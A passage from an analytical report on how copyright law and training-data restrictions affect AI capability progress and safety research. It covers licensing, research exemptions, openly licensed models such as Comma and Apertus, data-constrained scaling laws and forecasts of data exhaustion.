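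Judge Chhabria observed that a developer that loses on fair use will often just have to buy a licence, and will have to stop training only if it can't or won't pay. He called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers would halt AI development, given the billions or trillions of dollars that companies expect to earn. For a leading developer, then, copyright is mostly an expense, and the delay depends on how much computing power or how many staff the money would otherwise have paid for.

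Alsup's ruling on scanned books suggests a cheaper way to get training data. If buying and scanning a used book costs $10, which is only a guess, a developer could process 482,000 books for less than $5 million. A well-funded non-profit could afford that, and some universities already own that many books. But the ruling is only one trial judge's view, and it doesn't help with web pages or databases whose owners don't sell copies.

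### Why licences favour large firms

Large companies have several advantages if the law requires licences. A large company can spread the fee over many customers, while a safety group that publishes its results for free has no customers. The company can also afford lawyers to negotiate with hundreds of owners. Publishers have more reason to answer its emails, since a sale to a small buyer may not cover the cost of drawing up a contract.

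An owner can also refuse to sell at any price, as the Ross case shows. Thomson Reuters kept its headnotes from a competitor while training its own AI search tools on them. An owner that develops AI, or has sold exclusive rights to a company that does, might have the same reason to refuse a safety researcher who wants to build and release a model.

The record in *Kadrey* complicates this argument, because Meta had plenty of money and still couldn't get the licences it wanted. The rights to license books for AI training often belonged to individual authors rather than publishers, and the rights publishers did hold covered only certain regions. Some publishers apparently ignored Meta, and only one proposed a price. No organisation could license the rights of many authors at once.

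Supporters of licensing answer that collecting societies could be set up for AI training data. Radio stations already pay such societies, which license a whole catalogue and divide the money among their members, instead of negotiating with every songwriter. AI licence fees could depend on revenue, so that a company with billions in sales would pay a great deal and a university almost nothing. This would remove most of the large firms' advantage while still paying authors.

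Hwang and Levine doubt that a general scheme is workable. It would require measuring how much each source contributes to a model, persuading very different creators to accept one price, and running a central authority. The *Bartz* settlement somewhat weakens the objection about price, since claimants came forward for 91% of the books at a flat rate. But published books have identifiable authors and publishers, and the parties had a court to organise the process. Finding the owners of billions of web pages would be far harder, and a scheme that covered only books and newspapers would not affect most of a web corpus.

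The other correction is to exempt research. It costs authors little and needs no new organisation, but whether it works depends on who counts as a researcher.

### Who the research exemptions cover

University researchers have the best protection, since the EU's research exception covers them. The United States has no general exemption for research, but the fair use statute lists scholarship and research among its examples. Chhabria wrote that where copying harms the market, it could "matter a great deal" whether it was part of an academic or a for-profit project. A university therefore has a better chance of winning than Meta did, but it could still lose, and the cost of defending a lawsuit might deter it from copying.

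Non-profits outside universities can also qualify for the EU's research exception. In 2024 a Hamburg court accepted that LAION, a German non-profit, was doing scientific research when it compiled a free dataset of links to images with descriptions, even though companies also train on it. The exception applies only to organisations that are non-profit, put all their profits back into research, or have a public-interest mission recognised by a state.

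Copyright exceptions for research often leave out independent researchers, who do a fair amount of safety work on short grants. They can't use the EU's research exception unless they belong to a qualifying organisation, so opt-outs bind them as they bind companies. Germany's version also covers individuals with non-commercial aims. Since 2014, Britain has allowed anyone with lawful access to copy works for non-commercial research. In the United States, independent researchers can argue fair use, but a separate exemption for breaking the digital locks on e-books and films for text and data mining covers only people at non-profit colleges and universities.

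Safety teams inside AI companies have the weakest claim to special treatment. In Europe they must respect opt-outs, and in the United States a court would probably regard their work as part of a commercial project. But they may be the least affected in practice, because they can train on whatever the company has already licensed or collected. An outside group trying to check their results may not be able to get the same text.

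None of these laws specifically exempts safety research. A legislature could write an exemption that also covered companies, but a company could then train a model under the exemption and later sell it. Limiting the exemption to models that stay out of commercial products would prevent this, but would also exclude safety work on the models people use.

An exemption also has practical limits. It protects researchers from lawsuits but doesn't give them access to paywalled material or to websites that block crawlers. The EU and British rules require lawful access, so a researcher may still have to buy a subscription. They also don't give researchers a general right to publish the copied corpus, which makes it harder for others to repeat the work.

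### Rules that stop at the border

Strict copyright rules in one country might move training to countries with looser ones. Hwang and Levine make this argument about the United States. They name Japan, Singapore and Israel as places where the law allows developers to train on copyrighted data, and they expect China to benefit most if lawsuits hold back American companies. Both want US law to protect AI training, and Levine works at the Foundation for American Innovation, which filed one of the briefs that OpenAI quoted in its support.

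Hwang and Levine argue that China's rules are looser than they look. Guidelines that China's internet regulator issued in 2023 require developers to respect copyright, but they exempt models that aren't available to the Chinese public and models for research or industry. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reported in a paper that it had taken training text from Anna's Archive, a large shadow library. Hwang and Levine think this technically broke Chinese law. The government also helps developers by setting up data exchanges and opening public datasets to them, and Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen have local programmes.

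This is good evidence that Chinese developers can get copyrighted text, but it doesn't show much of a difference between China and the United States, because Meta downloaded Anna's Archive too. A difference would appear if American courts began to punish developers severely for training on copyrighted text while Chinese authorities continued to ignore it.

Hwang and Levine don't name a developer that has moved because of copyright, and moving would be expensive. By their count, 75% of the computing power in AI supercomputers is in the United States. A company can send a corpus to Tokyo in an afternoon, but it needs a data centre there with enough chips. But a large developer already rents computing power in many places and could choose where to do its next training run based on copyright law. A small safety group could rent servers in Japan too, but it would want a lawyer's opinion first.

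The EU applies its rules to every model on its market, which gives developers less reason to relocate. Regulators would still need to find out what a model had been trained on, and developers have disclosed less about this since the lawsuits began. If a restriction does push development abroad, it delays capabilities very little but still binds the researchers who stay.

### Joining copyright campaigns to gain time

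When artists began to protest against AI image generators in 2022, some people who worried about advanced AI thought it would be a mistake to support the artists merely to gain time. They argued that developers could still improve their algorithms and buy more computing power, and that restricting data would lead them to build a different kind of AI, which might be harder to make safe.

On this view, the campaigners have other aims, so the rules they propose would favour safety research only by coincidence. If a legislature allowed commercial training only on very freely licensed text, for example, a developer might be unable to get a dataset that would help make its models behave as intended. The law could also be hard to replace once businesses had adapted to it. If a later government lifted it, developers that had kept improving everything other than their training data might advance suddenly,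 leaving little time to respond.

The opponents of an alliance allowed one exception. If very powerful AI was less than about five years away, there might be no time to pass better rules, and a badly designed delay could be worth having. That exception matters more at the end of 2026 than it did in 2022.

The best reply is that the campaigns will continue whether or not anyone concerned about safety joins them. People who lose work to AI will demand new laws, and if safety researchers stay away, legislators may write those laws without exempting their research. It would make more sense for advocates to draft a proposal that pays authors and exempts research, ask the campaign groups whether they would accept it, and work with those that agree. Many authors might agree, since a free licence for a university laboratory would cost them very little.

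This is a convincing reason to negotiate over the content of copyright laws, but a weaker reason to support those laws to gain time. The lawsuits have so far cost a leading developer about a week's revenue. Exempting independent researchers and small non-profits would probably help safety research more than any delay caused by payments of that size.

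## Models trained only on openly licensed or permitted text

If a law required permission for all training text, most developers would have to rely on text that is free to use. Two projects have trained language models under similar rules. Comma's developers used only text that was in the public domain or openly licensed. Apertus's developers used publicly available text unless the owner had opted out.

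### The Common Pile

In June 2025 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and its partners released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources. They accepted a text if it was in the public domain or if its owner let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*). This rule includes Wikipedia and a great deal of open-source code but excludes texts whose licences forbid commercial use or altered versions. Many owners chose their licences without language models in mind, so even this corpus may include work by people who would object to AI training.

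Checking the licences was difficult because people often repost copyrighted material under a licence they have no right to give. Kandpal and colleagues used only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They rejected an existing collection of YouTube transcripts for this reason, then picked more than 2,000 channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million videos. For web pages, they searched 52 releases of Common Crawl for Creative Commons licences. Such a licence may cover only one photograph on a page, so they went through the 1,000 sites with the most text and kept those where the licence covered all the content.

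They also left out text generated by language models, because most models have been trained on unlicensed text and it was unclear whether anyone could put an open licence on their output. A law based on the same caution would also restrict synthetic data, unless the model that generated it was trained only on permitted text.

Kandpal and colleagues reduced the corpus from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8 by filtering it and removing duplicates, mostly by discarding nearly all the code. The filtered corpus has about 460 billion tokens, a thirteenth as many as Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. Patents make up more than a third of the filtered corpus, while openly licensed news sites contributed only 0.3 gigabytes. For training, Kandpal and colleagues used a quarter of the patents and repeated most of the better sources six times, producing a mixture of 1 trillion tokens.

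### Comma and its rivals

Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on this mixture, Comma 1T for one pass and Comma 2T for two. The table compares them with models of similar size whose developers used unlicensed text. MMLU is the broad exam described earlier, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, with the model given ten attempts at each.

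| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

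Both Comma models average higher than the Llama model trained on the same number of tokens, but only because of the two programming tests among the eleven. On the other nine, Llama 1 leads Comma 1T by 59.9 to 58.9, and Llama 2 leads Comma 2T by 62.1 to 60.6. Programmers have released so much code under open licences that a rule allowing only openly licensed training text would hardly affect models' basic programming ability. It would affect their knowledge of everyday life more, since people rarely put an open licence on what they write about it.

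The comparison also slightly favors Comma, because the Llama models date from 2023 and developers had learned a good deal about filtering and mixing text by 2025. Some of Comma's score therefore reflects newer methods, which would presumably have improved a model trained on unlicensed text too.

### The same training on different corpora

To compare the texts themselves, Kandpal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models the same way, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on Comma's mixture scored 40.8 on average. Models trained on three earlier collections of open text scored between 36.2 and 37.6. The model trained on FineWeb, the filtered web corpus, did best with 43.7.

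The model trained on Comma's mixture did as well as the one trained on FineWeb on school science questions and slightly better on MMLU. It did worse mostly on tests of common sense, scoring 39.9 against 48.2 on HellaSwag and 65.8 against 73.4 on PIQA, which asks how to do everyday physical tasks.

In its blog post announcing the corpus, *The Common Pile v0.1*, EleutherAI explains that FineWeb's makers started with far more text, so they could filter more strictly and keep only the best. A third corpus, OSCAR, supports this explanation. It also comes from the web, but its makers filtered it much less, and the model trained on it scored 40.9, almost the same as the model trained on Comma's mixture. EleutherAI expects models trained on open text to improve as the supply grows. The supply is growing, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

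But stricter selection is probably only part of the explanation, because it should have helped FineWeb with science questions too. Kandpal and colleagues also cite research finding that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text such as personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports. The Common Pile has little of this, and adding more patents and research papers wouldn't supply it.

### Apertus and the retroactive opt-outs

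Apertus is a family of language models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The first versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, came out in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) pretrained both on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English.

Like Fan and colleagues, they removed pages from sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, including copies Common Crawl had made as early as 2013. They checked the million English-language sites and the million sites in other languages that had supplied the most text, and treated a site's text as permitted if they couldn't get its robots.txt file. The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

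The next table gives the models' scores before post-training. The first two score columns are averages over several tests, many of them multilingual, and MMLU is one of the knowledge tests.

| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
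| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 71.9 |

The 8-billion-parameter Apertus performed about as well as the Llama model of the same size, which Meta had trained on about as many tokens. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored far lower than its rivals on tests of knowledge. Moving from the smaller model to the larger one raised the MMLU score by 12.5 points for Llama but only 3.6 for Apertus.

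The missing pages may have lowered Apertus's score, but there are other likely causes. Unlike the smaller Apertus, the larger one did not improve at the end of training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that its learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, was too low, but their schedule left no time to test other values. They also devoted a large share of the training to languages that MMLU doesn't cover, removed the 5% of web documents that a classifier rated most toxic in each of nine languages, and used a training method that keeps the model from memorizing text word for word. OLMo 2 32B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, did better with less than half as many parameters, so a fully open model can do well on MMLU.

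The opt-outs therefore probably explain little of the larger model's deficit. This is consistent with Fan and colleagues' finding that the data compliance gap was about zero on small models.

### Later models and other languages

The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. As Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Apertus 1.5*, the team trained its existing models further, on about 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller one and 2 trillion for the larger. The new material included images and audio. The team again applied opt-outs retroactively, "where possible" according to the Swiss AI Initiative's download page, *Apertus v1.5 8B*. The new models beat the old ones on nearly every test, and the smaller one followed instructions better than any other model in the comparison. Still, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models whose developers publish all their data remain less capable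 than other open-weight models.

*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that weaknesses on important tasks still make it hard for Apertus to compete. Artificialy, a Swiss company, often prefers Apertus for translation but told Ibrahim that the model is behind other open-weight models on multi-step tasks.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish text from before 1918. The largest has 349 million parameters, a twentieth of Comma's size. Its author rented the computing power without outside funding, so one person can afford to train models this small under a licence-only rule. But this isn't evidence about what a large developer could achieve.

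Such a rule would limit training in other languages much more than in English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest openly licensed German corpus to date. It has 154.6 billion tokens from 41 sources, a third of what Comma's developers had after filtering. Nearly half is news, mostly from historical newspaper archives, another third is mainly literature, and half a percent is scientific text. Gienapp and colleagues started with the German part of an earlier open corpus, which stricter licence and quality checks reduced from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion.

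### How far behind these models are

One measure of the delay is how much earlier unrestricted models of the same size reached the same scores. Llama 2, released in July 2023, had a higher average than Comma 1T, and DeepSeek LLM, released in November 2023, had a higher average than Comma 2T. The Comma models came out in June 2025, so they were between a year and a half and two years behind. The smaller Apertus model was more than a year behind on MMLU, where Llama 3.1 8B had beaten its score by July 2024, but it was not behind that model on language understanding. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy told Ibrahim that he estimated Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. That is a larger gap than being two years behind models of the same size, because the best models can be any size.

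Most of this lag comes from smaller budgets and a late start. Comma was trained on as many tokens as Meta's Llama was in 2023, and got similar results. The comparison with FineWeb is a better measure of how much the licence-only rule itself lowered scores, and the difference there was 2.9 points. On Comma's eleven tests, unrestricted models of about this size gained 17.9 points in the 26 months between Llama 1 and Qwen 3, or about 0.7 points a month. At that rate, 2.9 points is a delay of about four months. This estimate is crude, because the 2.9 points come from smaller models and a slightly different set of tests, but the delay is clearly much shorter than the whole lag.

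EleutherAI and its partners also spent two years collecting the text for the Common Pile, though other developers can now download it for free. Opt-outs seem to have delayed Apertus hardly at all, and Magnolfi thinks catching up would take more training runs, computing power and investment.

The four months apply only to developers with small budgets. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens. To train on that many tokens, a developer would have to repeat Comma's filtered text about 78 times, and a model gains less from each repetition. The rule therefore limits how much a developer can usefully spend on training, and the richest developers would reach that limit first. They could raise it by buying licences for books and newspapers, but they would probably still have far less text than the web provides.

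Under a licence-only rule, a safety group that trains small models could download the Common Pile and lose little, while a leading developer might lose a lot. Crawler blocks and licence fees, by contrast, burden small groups at least as much as large ones. The safety group's advantage would disappear if the licence-only rule applied only to newly collected text, because the leading developers already hold years of web pages.

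### What they leave untested at the frontier

Neither project tests what the most capable developers could do under such a rule. The largest Comma model has 7 billion parameters, and Kandpal and colleagues evaluated it mostly on multiple-choice questions. They didn't measure its performance on long tasks with tools, which depends heavily on post-training. EleutherAI was still looking for openly licensed data for that stage.

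Apertus is larger and has had post-training, but EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, saying that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A company that did want to compete would spend far more on training a model on the same text.

It is also unclear how far a rule would let developers use other models in training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had one of Alibaba's Qwen models score possible answers to controversial questions, then trained Apertus to prefer the better ones. Alibaba doesn't publish the training data for that model. If a rule allowed this, developers could pass on some of what a scoring model learned from unlicensed text without copying the text. A legislature that wanted to slow capabilities would have to decide whether to ban the practice, and a ban would be hard to enforce because the scores leave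 little trace in the finished model.

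## Using more computing power on less text

A developer that loses part of its corpus can train on the rest several times, train a larger model on it, or train several models and combine their predictions. All three get more out of the same text, usually by using more computing power. How much a data restriction slows a developer therefore depends on how well computing power can replace text and whether the developer has enough computing power.

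### How the loss depends on the text

Researchers track pretraining by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the right token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A model with an average loss of 2.7 typically gives the right token a probability of about 7%.

The loss falls so steadily as models and corpora grow that researchers can fit a formula to small, cheap models and use it to predict the loss of larger ones. Such a formula is known as a scaling law. The most widely used one dates from 2022:

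L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain the terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. E is the loss that remains however large the model and the corpus are, because nobody can fully predict the next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text.

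A data restriction raises the last term, the data-dependent part of the loss, by an amount that depends on the exponent β. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) estimated β at 0.435 from models trained on part of Olmo 3's corpus. Opt-outs removed 8% of the text in FineWeb-Edu. With this β, losing 8% of the text raises the term by about 4%, a factor of (1/0.92)^0.435, and losing half raises it by about 35%, a factor of 2^0.435.

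The total loss rises much less. With the constants that Qin and colleagues fitted, a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion training tokens has a loss of about 2.71, and only 0.68 of that depends on the amount of data. Removing half the text raises the total loss to 2.95, and removing 8% raises it by less than 1%.

The formula treats all tokens alike, so it works best for a restriction that removes a bit of everything. It can't capture what happens when the missing 8% includes the text of most medical publishers.

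### What a second reading is worth

The standard law assumes that the model sees each token once. Qin and colleagues extended it to cover text that a developer repeats or paraphrases. They write D′ for the number of extra tokens and η for the value of an extra token compared with a fresh one, where 1 means equally useful and 0 means worthless:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

To find η, they trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens and up to 120 billion extra ones. An extra token was worth less the more of them they added. If r is the number of extra passes over the corpus, the extra passes together are worth

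η × r = R\* × (1 − e^(−r/R\*))

fresh copies of it. R\* is a ceiling. However often the model rereads the corpus, the extra passes can never be worth more than R\* fresh copies. The ceiling itself depends on the model and the corpus:

R\* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

For repetition, the fitted values are ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. Both exponents are negative, so the ceiling falls as the model grows and as the number of tokens per parameter rises.

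To make the paraphrases, Qin and colleagues had a small language model rewrite each document up to 16 times, for example as a table or a list of questions and answers. With 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrasing worked better than rereading for models below about 50 million parameters and worse for models above about 190 million. Their formula implies that paraphrasing adds almost nothing at 7 billion parameters. A stronger rewriting model might do better. The K2 team evidently found rewriting worthwhile, since its corpus includes a good deal of rewritten text.

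Models with the same loss also did about equally well on tests of reading and common sense, whether they had trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text. So a developer that gets back to its old loss by training on repeated text has probably recovered most of the capability too.

### Half a corpus, read twice

Suppose a developer plans to train a 600-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens, and a restriction takes away half of them. The remaining 6 billion tokens come to 10 per parameter, so

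ln R\* = 10.93 − 0.42 × ln 10 − 0.41 × ln 600,000,000 ≈ 1.68

and R\* is about 5.3. If the model reads the remaining text twice, r is 1, and the second reading is worth 5.3 × (1 − e^(−1/5.3)), or about 0.91 of a fresh copy. The developer has the equivalent of 1.91 × 6 billion, or about 11.5 billion tokens, which is 96% of the original corpus.

The table compares this with a 70-billion-parameter model that also starts with 20 tokens per parameter.

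| | 600 million parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 12 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Remaining half | 6 billion tokens | 700 billion tokens |
| Ceiling R\* | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| Value of the second reading compared with the first | 91% | 56% |
| Equivalent share of the original corpus | 96% | 78% |
| Rise in the data-dependent part of the loss | 2% | 12% |

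For a model with 70 billion parameters, even endlessly repeating the text in training would restore the equivalent of only 88% of the original corpus. This limit is mostly due to the larger corpus, since the fitted ceiling hardly changes with model size if the amount of text stays fixed.

The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens it processes, including repeats. Training a model on 6 billion tokens twice therefore takes the same computation as training it on 12 billion tokens once.

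The developer can make up the remaining difference with a larger model. By the same formula, it would need about 7% more parameters in the smaller case and 23% more in the larger one, with the same percentage increases in computing power. *Trends in AI*, updated by the research organisation Epoch AI on 5 November 2026, estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows by 23% in about seven weeks, which is roughly how far losing half its text would set back the developer of the larger model.

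That figure needs a lot of caution, because a 70-billion-parameter model is more than 100 times larger than any that Qin and colleagues trained. A formula they fitted to models of up to 30 million parameters predicted the loss of models up to 20 times larger reasonably well, but nobody has tested it on models another 100 times larger. Leading developers also tend to use many more than 20 tokens per parameter, which lowers the ceiling further.

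### Stretching 200 million tokens

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) examines how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text if computing power were unlimited. The experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, about a 75,000th of the amount used to train the largest K2-Horizon model.

The standard methods soon stopped working. After too many passes, the models began to overfit, meaning they memorized their training text and got worse at predicting new text. Making the models bigger didn't help much either, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

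Kim and colleagues found they could prevent this with much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorizing. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With weight decay tuned this way, larger models were always better.

They also trained ensembles, averaging the predictions of models with different random starting points. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a lower loss than their curve predicted for a single model of any size. This may be because each model learns different patterns from the same text.

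Kim and colleagues estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match what these methods could achieve together in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble they trained, of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text, and the best single model matched ordinary training on 2.09 times as much. They repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their curves suggest that the advantage would persist with more.

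An ensemble takes a lot of computing power to run because every model in it has to process each request. But a single 300-million-parameter model, trained on the original text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight models, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

In an experiment closer to the situation in a licensing dispute, they further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token mathematics corpus. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 on three mathematics tests, while a model trained in the standard way on the whole corpus averaged 39.2. A single model trained repeatedly on the 4 billion tokens averaged 35.8. A developer that could license only a small part of a specialist collection might therefore do about as well as one with all of it, provided it could pay for several models.

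A legislature that took away four-fifths of the text would still set developers back, because they could have used the same methods on the full corpus. If the methods multiply the value of text by the same factor at every scale, as Kim and colleagues expect, a developer with half the text still has half the effective text. The restriction then sets the developer back as much as it would without the methods, relative to what the developer could have achieved. Kim and colleagues' curves do suggest a smaller effect than Qin and colleagues found, because their exponents are about 0.24 instead of 0.435. At 0.24, halving the text raises the data-dependent part of the loss by about 18%.

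The methods reduce the effect of a restriction mainly for developers that wouldn't otherwise have used them. As long as fresh text is cheap, it makes more sense to train on that. Under a restriction, these developers use more computing power to make up for the missing text.

### When repetition does harm

For a few years, the usual advice was not to repeat text more than about four times. It came from experiments published in 2023 by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text and further passes helped less. Their scaling law put a fixed ceiling on the benefit of repetition, so in it extra passes could become useless but never harmful.

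Newer work has replaced that rule. Qin and colleagues find that four passes is about right only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should make fewer. Lovelace and colleagues go further and add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P × R × N/U

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and P is a constant. A repeated token counts fully as training text in their law, but each extra pass adds to the penalty, which is larger for big models with little text. They fitted the law to hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes. In the most detailed version, each pass does more damage than the one before.

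The new law changes how a developer short of text should spend its computing power. For 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the best model under the 2023 law had 950 million parameters and was trained for seven passes over the text, while the best under the new law had 2.2 billion parameters and was trained for three. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model predicted new text better. They also found that strong weight decay cut the penalty by about 70%, consistent with Kim and colleagues' earlier results.

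Qin and colleagues' law has no such penalty, so it probably overstates the value of heavy repetition. The omission affects the worked example less than it affects the limit for endless rereading, because the example uses only two passes, which is few by the standards of these experiments.

The standard scaling law may also understate how much the largest models lose when text is scarce. It implies that a given cut in text raises loss by the same amount at every model size, because N and D are in separate terms. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that scarce text hurt larger models more. They also found that adding copies of the text with randomly hidden tokens to the normal training text helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text, though it required more computation.

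Most of these experiments repeat the whole corpus. A restriction is more likely to make one kind of text scarce while the rest stays plentiful, which is easier for developers. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a small collection, such as German text or mathematical web pages, with abundant other text. The models could reuse the small collection 15 to 20 times before further repetition did harm, because the fresh text around it kept them from overfitting. A developer that kept a modest amount of medical text could probably reuse it in the same way.

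Sedova and colleagues also compared repeating the best text with accepting slightly worse text. After 30 billion training tokens, a model whose preferred text came from the top 1% of pages by quality had a loss of 2.80, compared with 2.33 for one whose preferred text came from roughly the top tenth. When good pages become scarce, a developer may get better results by including slightly worse pages than by continuing to repeat the best ones.

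### Who can afford the exchange

Any group that has enough computing power to pretrain a model on its whole corpus can instead train it twice on half the corpus. By Qin and colleagues' formula, this repetition works even better for small models, which helps safety groups that train them. Larger models and ensembles take more computing power. By Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb, each of the five models in their best ensemble would train on the text about 16 times, for a total of about 80 passes, compared with one in ordinary pretraining.

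Researchers also need a lot of computing power to find out which settings work. Qin and colleagues used more than 250,000 hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, to study just two methods on models of at most 600 million parameters. In 2024, academics with any access to such chips typically had between one and eight, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*. With eight H100s, the same experiments would take about three and a half years. They would take about five weeks with the 300 that Princeton bought that year, and 43 minutes with the 350,000 that Meta announced.

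The largest developers have kept spending more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the hypothetical safety group would spend its annual budget of $500,000 in about seven minutes.

In a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, academic AI researchers reported spending less than industry researchers but using similar amounts of hardware. But they were more likely to say that their needs were growing faster than their access. Several of the papers on scarce text come from universities, and Lovelace and colleagues used a computing cluster that New York State helps to fund. Public clusters like that one could let more safety groups make up for scarce text with more computing power, at least for small models.

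Most groups still couldn't use more computing power on less text at the scale of a leading developer. If a restriction removed half of everyone's text, a company could make up for much of the loss with larger models and ensembles, while a university group already training the biggest model it could afford would have little budget left to do the same. This disadvantage matters only for safety projects that involve pretraining, especially those that need large models.

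### When the public text runs out

Even without new restrictions, developers' demand for text is catching up with the supply. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that public text will run out between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. It puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index of the web held about 250 billion pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each, or roughly 510 trillion tokens in total, give or take a factor of four. They judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of this after removing duplicates and poor text. They multiplied the result by two to five because developers can train a model on the same text more than once. The low ends of these two ranges give about 100 trillion tokens and the high ends about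 1,000 trillion.

They estimated that Common Crawl alone held 130 trillion tokens before filtering. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the archive as having more than 300 billion pages and over 100 trillion tokens, so that estimate still looks about right.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the supply of web text grows by 0% to 10% a year, and Kim and colleagues use 3%. Training computation grows much faster, at fivefold a year. If a developer divides that increase evenly between a larger model and a larger corpus, the corpus has to grow by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five) each year. This is close to the yearly factor of 2.4 that Villalobos and colleagues measured for training corpora from 2010 to 2024.

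At that rate, the largest corpora would grow from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to nearly 60 trillion in 2026 and more than 300 trillion in 2028. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, somewhat ahead of the trend. The biggest American developers don't publish their figures, so they could be closer to the limit than the open models suggest.

In 2022 the same group wrongly forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It moved the date back after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and papers, and that models could read text several times. The text could also run out sooner than forecast. Many developers depart from the usual balance by training smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out by 2027 if developers used a moderate version of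 this strategy.

A restriction would make the text run out sooner, but not by much. When demand grows 2.4 times a year, removing half the stock brings the date forward by nine or ten months, and removing 8% by about five weeks.

Developers could then still make progress by training larger models on the same corpus. In a simple model by Villalobos and colleagues, this could bring the same gains as about 100 times more computing power in normal training before levelling off. At fivefold growth a year, the computing power used in normal training would take almost three years to increase 100-fold.

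Computing power may not keep growing that fast. Epoch AI reports that the total capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so leading developers can sustain fivefold growth only by using a larger share of the world's chips or training for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the top companies may capture a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more closely on chip production. A shortage of text would then hurt them more, because they would have less spare computing power to make up for it.

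### Whether progress would jump afterwards

Opponents of joining the artists' campaigns warned that AI might advance suddenly once a restriction ended, because developers would have kept improving everything else. People call this stored-up potential an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* examines this argument as it applies to limits on training computation, and most of it also applies to limits on data.

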